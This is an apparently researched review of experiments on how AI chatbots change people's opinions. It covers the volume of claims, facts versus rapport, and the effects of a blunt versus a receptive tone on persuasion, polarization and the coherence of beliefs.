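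Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Even so, their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took under a second.

For the next experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive. The researchers then limited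 another version of the AI to one reply of about 55 words every 92 seconds. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between this version and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

Participants were randomly assigned to the fast or the slow AI, so the restriction caused the 4.2-point difference in persuasion between them. This means that volume and speed together contribute to persuasion. It is less certain that the facts themselves persuaded people, but the other results are consistent with that explanation. The slow version made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the fast one. Participants rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale and felt they had learned less by a similar margin, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood were only 6 or 7 points lower. Across 13 groups of human and AI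 persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

The figures also imply that each further claim adds less than the one before. Losing two thirds of its claims cost the AI only about 30% of its effect. If every doubling of claims adds the same amount, the amount is about 2.6 points:

4.2 points ÷ log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 2.6 points per doubling

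This rule fits the debaters' modest improvement after coaching, since 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points. But it does not predict their tie with the slow AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report an increase of 1.6 claims, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The slow AI made 12, so it should have beaten them by more than 3 points. Either the debaters persuaded people more with each claim, or the restriction made the AI less persuasive in some way besides reducing its number of claims.

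People had to wait a minute and a half for each of the slow AI's replies, which gave them time to think of objections and may have made it less persuasive. They also rated the slow AI as 7.5 points more human-like, which may have changed how they treated it. The researchers leave open why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim might contribute a little, or having more claims might make it more likely that one of them suits the listener. People might also take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without absorbing much of it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

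So volume is a cause of the change in opinions, and the number of claims is a good but imperfect measure of whatever volume adds. The human persuaders reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the factual ones. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI.

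The AI also raised more money than canvassers did. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with the model Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The researchers had prompted Claude to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. In the petition experiments, by contrast, facts about the issue did little to persuade people to sign. People may be more likely to act when they are told what the action would accomplish than when they are given facts about the issue, but the researchers tested only one prompt in the donation study, so its results cannot confirm this.

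### Facts against rapport

A chatbot might change opinions because it is informative or because it is friendly, which could lower people's defences. Costello and colleagues tested two versions of the conspiracy chatbot that separate these qualities fairly well.

In one, the researchers told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them. Its opening messages scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than usual on rapport but about the same on factual rebuttal. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points, close to the usual 10.9. In the other, they told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning. Rapport stayed the same, specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation to 0.7, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. Among people who had leaned toward believing their theory, 5.7% ended up leaning against it, compared with 16.5% after the usual conversation.

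PsyPost reports a similar result from Lin's team, who had chatbots discuss elections with voters in Canada and Poland. The chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they argued without facts and evidence.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object to this method in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Forbidding a model to use facts may make it perform worse in general, they argue, and that could explain why it persuades less. The conspiracy transcripts give this some support. Besides telling more stories, the model without evidence appealed to sympathy for the people caught up in the events, such as the victims of 9/11, which may seem beside the point to someone who has just explained why they doubt the official account of an attack. The objection doesn't apply to the informative version, though, which lost much of its warmth but persuaded as well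 as before.

Costello and colleagues also tested a concise version of the chatbot, which used about half the words and made a third fewer claims. Belief fell by 13.8 points, and the shorter text did not detectably weaken the effect. This is compatible with the finding that volume matters. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 points for conspiracy theories too, going from 26 claims to 18 would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7. The result rules out the idea that the chatbot works mainly by overwhelming people with text, but quantity could still have a modest effect.

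After the conversation, the researchers asked participants to explain their reaction and used GPT-4o to sort the answers. The 584 people whose belief had fallen overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. The 474 whose belief had not fallen complained of shallow answers and insufficient evidence, and some thought the AI was biased. These explanations agree with the experiment's results, though people are not always good judges of what changed their minds and may prefer to credit evidence over charm.

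In the transcripts, too, belief fell further when the opening message contained more factual rebuttal or cited more sources and experts. Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. These correlations may not be causal, because a theory that is easy to refute invites more rebuttal and may also be easier to give up.

### Tailored messages and conversations

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared four ways of delivering much the same case. They asked 1,862 Americans about immigration and another 1,819 about the place of teachers' political views in the classroom, and had GPT-4 argue against each person's position. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one tailored to their personal traits and political beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued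 directly, and a fourth had a six-turn motivational interview, meant to draw out people's own reasons for changing their minds.

The researchers expected the effects to grow in that order, based on two theories. According to the first, a message works better when it fits its audience. According to the second, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people who think hard about good arguments change their minds more. Replying to an argument should make a person think about it.

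Nearly all the versions moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly the most persuasive. The exception was the motivational interview, which had no significant effect on opinions about immigration and was often the weakest version elsewhere. Participants also became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the view the AI had defended. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more between versions, so any advantage of tailoring or dialogue was probably smaller.

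The four versions may have had similar effects because they made similar arguments. When Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize each text in one sentence, the main arguments overlapped heavily across the versions. The interviewer introduced no new information and worked with whatever the participant said. If the arguments do most of the persuading, that would explain why it had a smaller effect.

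The result from Argyle and colleagues is compatible with the finding by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Adding 41% to an effect of 3 points gives an extra 1.2 points, too little for Argyle and colleagues to detect reliably. A nine-minute conversation also has room for more claims than a 200-word message, so part of its advantage may come from the amount of information rather than the exchange itself.

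### Do people argue back less against an AI?

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) looks at how people respond to what an AI writes. Tomaino and his co-author Jung had participants discuss matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, instructed to argue for the opposite of the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

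Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that an AI is hard to persuade. In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many explained that it cannot really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded. Someone who disagrees with a friend usually tries to persuade them, and in doing so rehearses the case for their own side. People have little reason to do this with an AI they think they cannot persuade, so they leave its argument unanswered.

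The same model was behind both labels, so better arguments cannot explain why the AI label made people easier to persuade. The role of arguing back is harder to establish, because the researchers randomized the label but let participants choose how much to argue. People who are starting to agree with the other view have less to object to, so arguing less could be partly a result of persuasion.

Research on conspiracy theories also limits how widely this explanation applies. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment in which the chatbot reduced belief about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert. People may object as little to an expert with evidence about a factual question as they do to a machine, whereas they readily object to a stranger's opinion about morning exercise. Costello and colleagues also presented some of their own conversations as a debate with the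 AI, which should have encouraged people to argue back, but belief in those conversations fell by 11.9 points, slightly more than usual. Each extra point of trust in AI, measured on a seven-point scale before the chat, was associated with a drop in belief about 2 points larger. But even people with relatively low trust became about 11 points less convinced.

Tomaino's account could also explain some of the persuasiveness the AI lost when it was slowed down in the contest with the debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The slowed AI seemed more human to participants, so they may have thought it more worth arguing with. Testing this would require a slow chatbot that some participants know is an AI and others believe is a person.

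### Differences between models

These findings are all averages over particular models, and the models differ. Chen and colleagues compared seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The chatbots argued about raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, rather than the average shift on a 100-point scale.

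In the first experiment, conversations with a chatbot raised support for the immigrant tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted under a minute, while the chatbot wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation, so the difference can't be attributed to the quality of the arguments alone.

Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive in both experiments. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 persuaded 18.7% of participants, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4, after subtracting the change in the comparison group. These overall figures have wide margins of error because the effects varied between issues and between sides. But the order was the same for both issues, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that a Claude model, Opus 4.6, was consistently the most persuasive of those they tested.

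Chen and colleagues used the factual prompt that had worked best in the "levers" study and found no overall benefit. The prompt cut the effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points with GPT-5, and from 17.1 to 12.7 with the older GPT-4.1. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it, but the gains were small compared with their margins of error. Telling a model to offer more evidence may help little if it already offers plenty, and may displace something useful. With the factual prompt, GPT-5 made fewer moral appeals and fewer suggestions of concrete action.

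The researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged the user to do something, such as signing a petition. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable association with opinion change, and openly rebutting the user was associated with smaller shifts. The user's reactions may explain which strategies the chatbot used, since it is likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already being persuaded and to keep rebutting someone who isn't. These associations therefore don't show that evidence is useless or that disagreement backfires. The randomized comparison of prompts is better evidence, and it shows that an instruction to include many facts can make one model more persuasive and another less so.

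## What a blunt or hostile tone changes

Judging by the conspiracy chatbot that merely informed people, a cool manner makes a chatbot only slightly less persuasive, if at all. But a chatbot can lack warmth without being blunt, and a blunt one might change how people feel about those who disagree with them even if it doesn't change their opinions. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the chatbot's manner while keeping its position constant.

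### One position, three manners

Hruschka and Appel ran two such experiments in early 2025, with 1,035 American adults in the final samples. All their political chatbots argued against the participant's most extreme opinion, but the system prompts specified different wording. The blunt chatbot, which the researchers called "unreceptive", had instructions to avoid receptive wording and use language that signals the opposite. The receptive chatbot had the reverse instructions.

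A third version, the listening chatbot, followed the receptive instructions and also ended every message with active listening, which means showing non-judgmental interest in what someone thinks. People do this in conversation by nodding and paraphrasing, for example, while the chatbot mainly asked questions. A comparison group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

The instructions drew on research into arguments between people, such as *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*. They specified which kinds of wording to use, so the model did not have to define receptiveness itself.

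The first experiment ran from 29 to 31 January and used all four chatbots, with 508 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The second ran on 19 February with a sample of 527 people that resembled the US population in age, gender, race and ethnicity. It left out the receptive chatbot without active listening so that the other groups could be larger.

The prompts changed the chatbots' language substantially. On a software measure of receptiveness, the receptive and listening chatbots scored between 2.4 and 4.1 standard deviations higher than the blunt and neutral ones. Participants in the second experiment rated the listening chatbot 3.5 standard deviations above the blunt one for how well it listened. These scores describe wording and don't show whether the chatbots argued equally well. Hedging softens an argument, and a question takes up space that another counterargument could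 have filled, so the experiments don't isolate tone completely, though they do so better than most.

### Opinions softened either way, but feelings did not

Hruschka and Appel measured attitude extremity as the distance, from 0 to 5, between a person's answer and the middle of the scale. To measure feelings toward a person who would disagree, they used a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (extremely cold) to 100 (extremely warm) and ratings of how well six traits, such as selfish, intelligent and open-minded, described that person.

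The table gives standardized effects for the two experiments combined. Positive numbers mean the first chatbot named in the column left people less extreme, warmer or more willing. The two figures marked "implied" come from subtracting one published effect from another.

| Outcome | Listening vs neutral | Listening vs blunt | Blunt vs neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.28 |
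| Warmth toward an opponent | 0.23 | 0.55 | −0.32 (implied) |
| Favourable view of an opponent's traits | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 (implied) |
| Willingness to talk to an opponent | – | 0.29 | – |
| Willingness to talk to the same AI again | – | 1.35 | – |

The blunt and listening chatbots made opinions less extreme by about the same amount. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations, probably about a third of a point on the five-point measure, since changes in extremity had a standard deviation of roughly 1.15. The confidence interval for the difference between the two chatbots rules out a gap of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, but that is large compared with the whole effect, so one manner could still be noticeably better than the other. The first experiment alone found no significant difference in extremity between any of its four groups, so the conclusion that both chatbots reduce extremity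 depends on combining the two experiments.

Feelings toward opponents are a different matter. The listening chatbot left people warmer than the neutral chat did, and much warmer than the blunt chatbot did. The main text of the article does not compare the blunt chatbot with the neutral chat on this outcome, but the two published effects imply the answer:

0.23 − 0.55 = −0.32

The groups were of similar size, so this figure should have about the same margin of error as the published ones, which gives a range of roughly −0.48 to −0.16. A blunt political argument apparently left people colder toward their opponents than a chat about firefighters did. Hruschka and Appel warn that unreceptive chatbots could increase polarization compared with the control group. For the trait ratings, however, the same subtraction gives 0.31 − 0.31 = 0, so people who had talked with the blunt chatbot described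 their opponents no more harshly than the comparison group did.

The effect was larger in the first experiment. That experiment's published contrasts imply that the blunt chatbot lowered warmth by 0.56 standard deviations relative to the neutral chat, so the effect in the second must have been well below the average of 0.32. People in the second experiment started at an average of 39 degrees. The coefficients imply that they warmed by about 5 degrees after the listening chatbot and about 1.5 after the neutral chat, and cooled by about 1 degree after the blunt chatbot. Most of the gap between the blunt chatbot and the other two therefore came from warming in the other groups. The first experiment recruited only partisans, who may react more strongly to being contradicted, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

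The two measures may give different results because irritation with a chatbot could easily affect a quick report of feeling, whereas a judgment about whether opponents are selfish or intelligent draws on what a person already believes about them.

Argyle et al. also found that their persuasive messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on whether people treated their political opponents as fellow participants in a democracy.

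### Humility and the wish to keep talking

The listening chatbot also raised intellectual humility about the issue (d = 0.26). Participants rated their agreement with statements, including one about being open to new information that might change their view. In the second experiment, which measured humility before and after the chat, the listening chatbot raised the average by about 0.17 points more than the neutral chat and 0.25 more than the blunt one, on a seven-point scale. These changes are small, and people who say they are open to new information may not act that way.

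Hruschka and Appel argue that humility helped make opinions less extreme. They estimate this indirect effect at 0.04 points on the five-point measure of extremity, a small fraction of the total effect. The blunt chatbot softened opinions just as much without raising humility above the comparison group's level, so most of the change must have had another cause. The counterarguments are the most likely cause, since both chatbots supplied them.

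Tone had its largest effect on whether people wanted to talk to the chatbot again. The listening and blunt versions differed by 1.35 standard deviations on this measure, almost five times the effect on opinions. The listening version also made people more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them, by 0.29 standard deviations. People only stated this willingness, and nobody in the experiments had to have such a conversation.

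Participants adopted some of the chatbot's manner. Those who talked to the listening chatbot wrote more receptively than those who talked to the blunt one (d = 0.61). The difference disappeared after the chat, when Hruschka and Appel asked people in the second experiment to reply to another participant's opinion on a different topic.

### Is courtesy enough?

In the first experiment, the receptive chatbot that asked no questions did no better than the neutral chat at warming people toward their opponents (d = −0.01), and its advantage on the trait ratings could be due to chance (0.21, interval −0.03 to 0.46). But it did clearly better than the blunt chatbot, by 0.55 on the thermometer and 0.33 on the traits.

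Courteous wording alone may therefore only prevent the damage that bluntness causes. The listening chatbot's additional benefit might come from its questions, which would fit research on people. *Listening to understand (2024)* notes that disagreements can polarize attitudes when they put people on the defensive, and examines what happens if one side genuinely listens. But Hruschka and Appel dropped the receptive chatbot from the second experiment because the first had not shown that it worked differently from the listening one. It remains unclear whether a chatbot that argues politely would do better by also asking questions.

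Participants in both experiments knew that no person was listening, but they still reported more shared warmth with the listening chatbot. Those who reported more of it also rated their opponents' traits more favourably. The researchers did not randomize this feeling, so it may be a sign that the conversation went well rather than the reason it did. The association between shared warmth and thermometer ratings was too uncertain to show whether the two were related.

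### How reactance works

The blunt chatbot's success in softening opinions is surprising given the well-known theory of reactance, the resistance that arises when people feel their freedom to decide is under pressure. It begins when someone pushes a person toward one option in a choice she regards as her own, such as what to eat or how to vote. Wording such as "you should" makes the push more obvious than "you might consider". If she notices it, she may become angry and look for faults in the message. She can then restore her sense of freedom by ignoring the advice, or by holding to her original choice more firmly than before. Psychologists call the second response a boomerang effect.

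The process can stop at any of these points. A person may not mind the pressure, or may be annoyed and still accept that the other side is right, so anger at a chatbot does not prove that it failed to persuade.

*Polite But Boring?*, presented at a 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, measured several of these steps. In the study, 158 Americans imagined situations in which they were about to go against a sensible goal. In one, a person with high blood pressure has decided to eat better but wants fast food for dinner. In another, someone who wants to reduce emissions plans to fly. Participants told a chatbot what they intended to do, and GPT-4o generated one or two sentences to correct them. Each person was given one scenario with personal consequences and one with consequences for society.

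The direct chatbot told people what not to do and what to do instead. The polite one made suggestions and left the decision to the user. The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage, appearing to let a judgment slip and then correcting itself. If a user said she was having a burger, it might start to call that a terrible idea, stop at "terr–", and ask whether she had thought about a salad.

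| Outcome | Direct | Polite | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Perceived threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Perceived persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Comments indicating a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Politeness reduced anger and the sense of threat, and people found the polite chatbot the most persuasive. In about half of the comments on the direct chatbot, participants indicated that it had not changed their plans, compared with 27% for the polite one. A few described a boomerang effect. One participant, whom the chatbot had told to go to bed, wrote that it "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm".

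The researchers also describe a trade-off between reactance and engagement, because several participants called the polite chatbot bland or monotone, while some enjoyed the leaking one as a kind of sarcastic friend. The evidence on engagement is weaker, consisting of comments and ratings of surprise. Surprise is not always welcome, since people who disliked the direct chatbot were surprised by its bossiness. The three styles did not differ significantly in ratings of whether the message grabbed participants' attention or made them stop and think. The researchers did not measure whether people would use the livelier chatbot for longer.

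The comparison between the direct and polite styles is also flawed. The direct chatbot was prompted that it need not add reasons, while the other two were free to explain themselves, so some of its poor results may reflect a lack of argument. The statistical tests also appear to treat each participant's two sets of ratings as independent, which makes the results look somewhat more certain than they are. This is unlikely to explain the differences in anger and threat, which are large.

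Average anger ratings were all well below the middle of the scale, so even the direct chatbot mostly caused mild annoyance. In the scenarios about society, people found it less persuasive than in the personal ones and slightly more annoying (2.63 against 2.26 for anger, a difference that could be due to chance). One participant objected that a chatbot shouldn't push them to vote.

That objection makes it more puzzling that the blunt chatbot in the political experiments did not backfire. A likely explanation is that it argued with people, telling them why their view of gun regulation might be wrong and letting them reply over at least six messages, whereas the direct chatbot in *Polite But Boring?* gave an order and ended the conversation. People may resent being told what to do more than being told they are wrong. No experiment has compared a blunt order with a blunt argument on the same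 topic, so this is only a conjecture.

### Disliking a chatbot and resisting it

How persuasive people find a chatbot may be a poor predictor of what they will do. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked about a charity with one of eight chatbots. Each chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality affected what people thought of it but not their decisions about donating.

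People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, cared less about the cause, and found the chatbot less trustworthy and less competent, yet they tended to donate more. The higher donations are surprising because people who trusted their chatbot more were also more likely to give. Genç and colleagues see a risk of manipulation, since a chatbot could profit from making people feel bad. An unpleasant chatbot can evidently influence people who don't like it. But pessimism is different from rudeness, and a gloomy chatbot may have made the need seem greater.

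### Concession and refutation on Reddit

Outside the laboratory, a softer approach is associated with more success in changing people's views. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, analysed discussions from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The original poster awards a symbol called a delta to replies that succeed. The archive they used contains 3,051 posts and over 293,000 comments, all written by people to other people.

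They had a language model identify the strategies in each reply and sorted the strategies into ten groups, some of which appear below. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how each strategy related to the chance of a delta. A positive coefficient means that replies using that strategy won deltas more often, other things being equal.

| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
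| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Emotional appeals and manipulation | +0.02 (could be chance) |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and changing the subject | −0.48 |

The coefficients cannot simply be converted into odds for a typical reply, because the regression also lets the effect of each strategy vary with a language model's forecast of whether the thread would end in a delta. Their order is still informative, with concession at the top and refutation near the bottom.

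Freeborn and colleagues suggest that concession works by establishing common ground, after which people are more willing to consider evidence. In their model, a direct attack might fail even with perfectly rational people, because how someone interprets new evidence depends on her other beliefs, including how trustworthy she thinks the speaker is. If a challenge draws attention to the background beliefs on which two people differ most, the same evidence can make them disagree more. Conceding something first might bring those background beliefs closer together.

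The data can't show that this happened, because nobody randomized the replies and people choose their strategies in response to the conversation. As in the chatbot conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, refutation may be a response to someone who isn't being persuaded.

The categories also do not separate tone from argument. "Challenging" includes both pointing out a flaw, which can be done courteously, and dismissing an argument altogether. Emotional appeals include personal attacks, emotional language and rhetorical questions, so the coefficient of 0.02 is not specific to insults. A language model did most of the coding with limited human oversight. The forum's users have also asked to hear the other side, and its moderators require good faith.

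A delta is also public, so a poster may be more willing to give one to a courteous opponent than to a rude one, even if both changed her opinion by the same amount. This would reconcile the Reddit data with Hruschka and Appel's experiments, in which tone had little effect on opinions recorded on a private scale but a large effect on how people regarded the other side. Tone may also matter more between people, who have pride at stake in front of one another, than between a person and a machine. The randomized experiments are stronger evidence of what a chatbot's tone does, because only they rule out the possibility that gentler replies went to people who were easier to persuade.

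### Confronting people about their own hostility

A chatbot can also confront people about what they have done. For *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. They invited users to talk to a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 if moderators had removed their comments and software had also rated those comments as toxic. The 893 people who agreed received no payment. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot or to a comparison group that had no conversation.

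The first wave was more confrontational than the second. Its invitation mentioned the removed comment, and the chatbot's opening message asked why the person had written it. Depending on the version, the chatbot then told stories, cited the community's norms or simply explained what was wrong with the comment. Many people became defensive or found the chatbot condescending, so Foote and colleagues wrote a more casual chatbot for the second wave. It began by asking what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the person had ever done something online they were not proud of.

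| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility from the user | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations in which the user reflected on their conduct | 12% | 34% |

The direct approach got more people to respond, but the gentler one led to better conversations. Much of the gentler approach's advantage disappears when results are counted per person invited, as a moderator might count them. If 20% of people accept and 12% of conversations include reflection, that is about 2.4 reflective conversations per 100 people invited. The figure for the second wave is 3.1. These figures are rough, because some people who accepted went into the comparison group and others never answered the chatbot's first message.

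Comparing the two waves also does not isolate the effect of confrontation, because people were not randomly assigned to them and the invitation, opening question, tone and prompt all changed between them. The milder invitation may have attracted milder people. The chatbot itself was not hostile in either wave. It stayed calm when users insulted it, and some users who tried to provoke it gave up.

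Within each wave, the comparison with people who had no conversation was randomized. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, none of the chatbots significantly changed how toxic people's comments were, how much they posted or how often moderators removed their comments. In the second wave, account suspensions did not change either. People who had reflected on their behaviour did not improve detectably more than those who had been hostile. Users with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, so the best conversations may have been with people who seldom misbehaved and had little room to improve.

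### Firm, but not abusive

Almost all of this evidence concerns chatbots that are firm, curt or tactless. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot ran on a commercial model with its safety filters on. *Polite But Boring?* tested a direct chatbot that told people to eat vegetables. Experiments in which an AI mocks or insults people for their opinions seem very rare, and the researchers who designed "antagonistic AI" tried their most abusive prompts only on themselves.

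The blunt chatbot made people colder, which gives some reason to expect that open contempt would make them colder still. Its effect on their opinions is harder to predict. Blunt counterarguments softened opinions without provoking reactance, but an insult contains no argument and might provoke it.

Rudeness can have useful effects in other settings. *Polite But Boring?* describes an experiment by Rea and colleagues with a robot that encouraged people to exercise. Participants found the polite robot friendly but sometimes insincere, while the impolite one made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. They had an opponent to beat and a task on which to prove the robot wrong, unlike someone defending a view on gun regulation.

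## Whether challenge makes a person's views more coherent

Most of the experiments described so far tracked one opinion at a time. But when one belief changes and the beliefs connected to it don't, a person's views can become less coherent. Suppose a chatbot convinces the user who wants to ban cars that her city has hardly any night buses, yet she still expects a ban to leave nobody stranded. Her beliefs are now less coherent, even though she has learned something true. To find out whether challenge makes people's views more coherent, researchers have to measure several beliefs and the links between them.

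### Three meanings of coherence

"Coherence" can mean that a person's beliefs could all be true at once. The idea extends to degrees of belief, which should obey the laws of probability. For example, nobody should think that rain and wind together are more likely than rain. Researchers can measure this kind of coherence by asking a person how likely several related statements are, then calculating how far the answers are from the nearest set of probabilities that obeys those laws.

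Coherence can also mean that a person's principles fit her judgments about particular cases, which the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People approach it by working back and forth between the two, revising either a principle or a judgment when they conflict. The user who objects to the peak-hour charge on behalf of low-paid workers, but not to the ban, has not reached it. To measure it, a researcher can ask for a principle, present cases that the principle should settle, and count the conflicts. It also helps to ask whether the person sees a relevant difference between the cases, since an apparent conflict may be an exception she had not mentioned.

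Political scientists often define coherence as how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts her opinion on another, which Philip Converse called "constraint" in 1964. They usually measure it as a correlation across a population, which is little evidence of how any one person reasons. A voter who copies her party's positions on guns, taxes and immigration strengthens the correlation without having connected the three issues, while a voter who has carefully worked out an unusual combination weakens it. And if a chatbot lowered everyone's support for a car ban by exactly ten points, the correlation with every other opinion would stay the same, even if the change made one person's views more consistent and another's less.

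### One inconsistency, several repairs

Let A be the statement that the city will not add night buses, and B the statement that a car ban would leave many night workers unable to get to work. The user thinks A is 80% likely. If A is true, she thinks B is 90% likely. But when someone asks her about B on its own, she says 30%. These answers conflict, because B must be at least as likely as A and B together:

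P(B) ≥ P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

She can restore consistency by changing any one of the three answers.

| Repair | Change | What a chatbot could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Raise B | From 0.3 to at least 0.72 | She has already accepted both steps of the argument |
| Lower A | From 0.8 to at most about 0.33 | The council has set money aside for night buses |
| Lower B given A | From 0.9 to at most 0.375 | Night workers could cycle or share taxis |

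A chatbot that opposes the ban would accept her first two answers and press her to raise the third. One that defends the ban would challenge the first two. Either conversation could leave her answers consistent, but her view of what the ban would do would depend on which chatbot she talked to.

Her new beliefs could also be less accurate. Forecasters often score a probability by its squared error, which is the square of its distance from 1 if the statement turns out true and from 0 if it turns out false. If the ban goes ahead and the night workers still get to work, her original 0.3 for B has a squared error of 0.09, while the "repaired" 0.72 has a squared error of 0.52.

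Consistency can still help with accuracy. Suppose she adjusts all three answers a little, to 0.6 for A, 0.75 for B given A, and 0.45 for B. These are consistent, and their total squared error is lower than that of her original answers whether or not A and B turn out to be true, provided the conditional answer is scored only when A is true. This is an example of a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which says that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a lower squared error whatever happens. But this isn't true of every consistent set. Raising her answer for B alone makes her more accurate only if B is true, and a persuader has little reason to suggest adjusting all three instead.

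People can also draw different conclusions from the same facts, depending on which of their values a chatbot brings up. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, asked 336 Americans about defence spending before and after a conversation with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate budget information, but one was neutral and the other two framed it through values such as pacifism or economic conservatism. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that favoured cuts lowered people's preferred spending and the one that favoured increases raised it.

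A third of the conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, and over half of the liberals who talked to the one favouring increases, strengthened their original position. This can also keep a person's views coherent, if they reject the chatbot's framing rather than their own values. These proportions are uncertain, though, because they come from small subgroups and the analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited.

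### Whether changing one belief changes others

If people keep their beliefs coherent, changing one should change those that depend on it. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known test of this. In the first experiment, participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot either argued against a theory the participant had described or discussed a neutral topic. Belief in the described theory fell by 16.8 points more among participants whose theory was challenged than among those who discussed a neutral topic.

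Belief in the other theories also fell, by an average of 3.05 points after the persuasive conversation, while it rose by 1.64 points in the comparison group. Many participants had never believed most of these theories, so their ratings had little room to fall. For theories that a participant had rated above the midpoint, belief dropped by 9.39 points after the persuasive conversation and by 3.32 points in the comparison group, where regression to the mean probably explains much of the drop. The difference of about 6 points is a little over a third of the effect on the theory discussed in the conversation. Two months later, the difference was still 5.3 points.

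These are the original figures, which Costello and colleagues have since corrected. *Science*, which published the article, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that Costello and colleagues had found that they applied the screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data, released in September 2026, reduce the first experiment from 774 people to 748, and the accompanying abstract still reports an effect on unrelated conspiracies. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

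The spillover to other conspiracy theories could mean that people's views became more coherent. Many of these theories share a premise, such as that officials routinely lie about major events, and someone who comes to doubt that premise has reason to doubt several theories. But participants might also have become warier of anything that sounded like a conspiracy, or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect was still present after two months, so a passing mood is an unlikely explanation. To tell whether people reasoned from one theory to another, the researchers would need to know how each participant thought the theories were connected.

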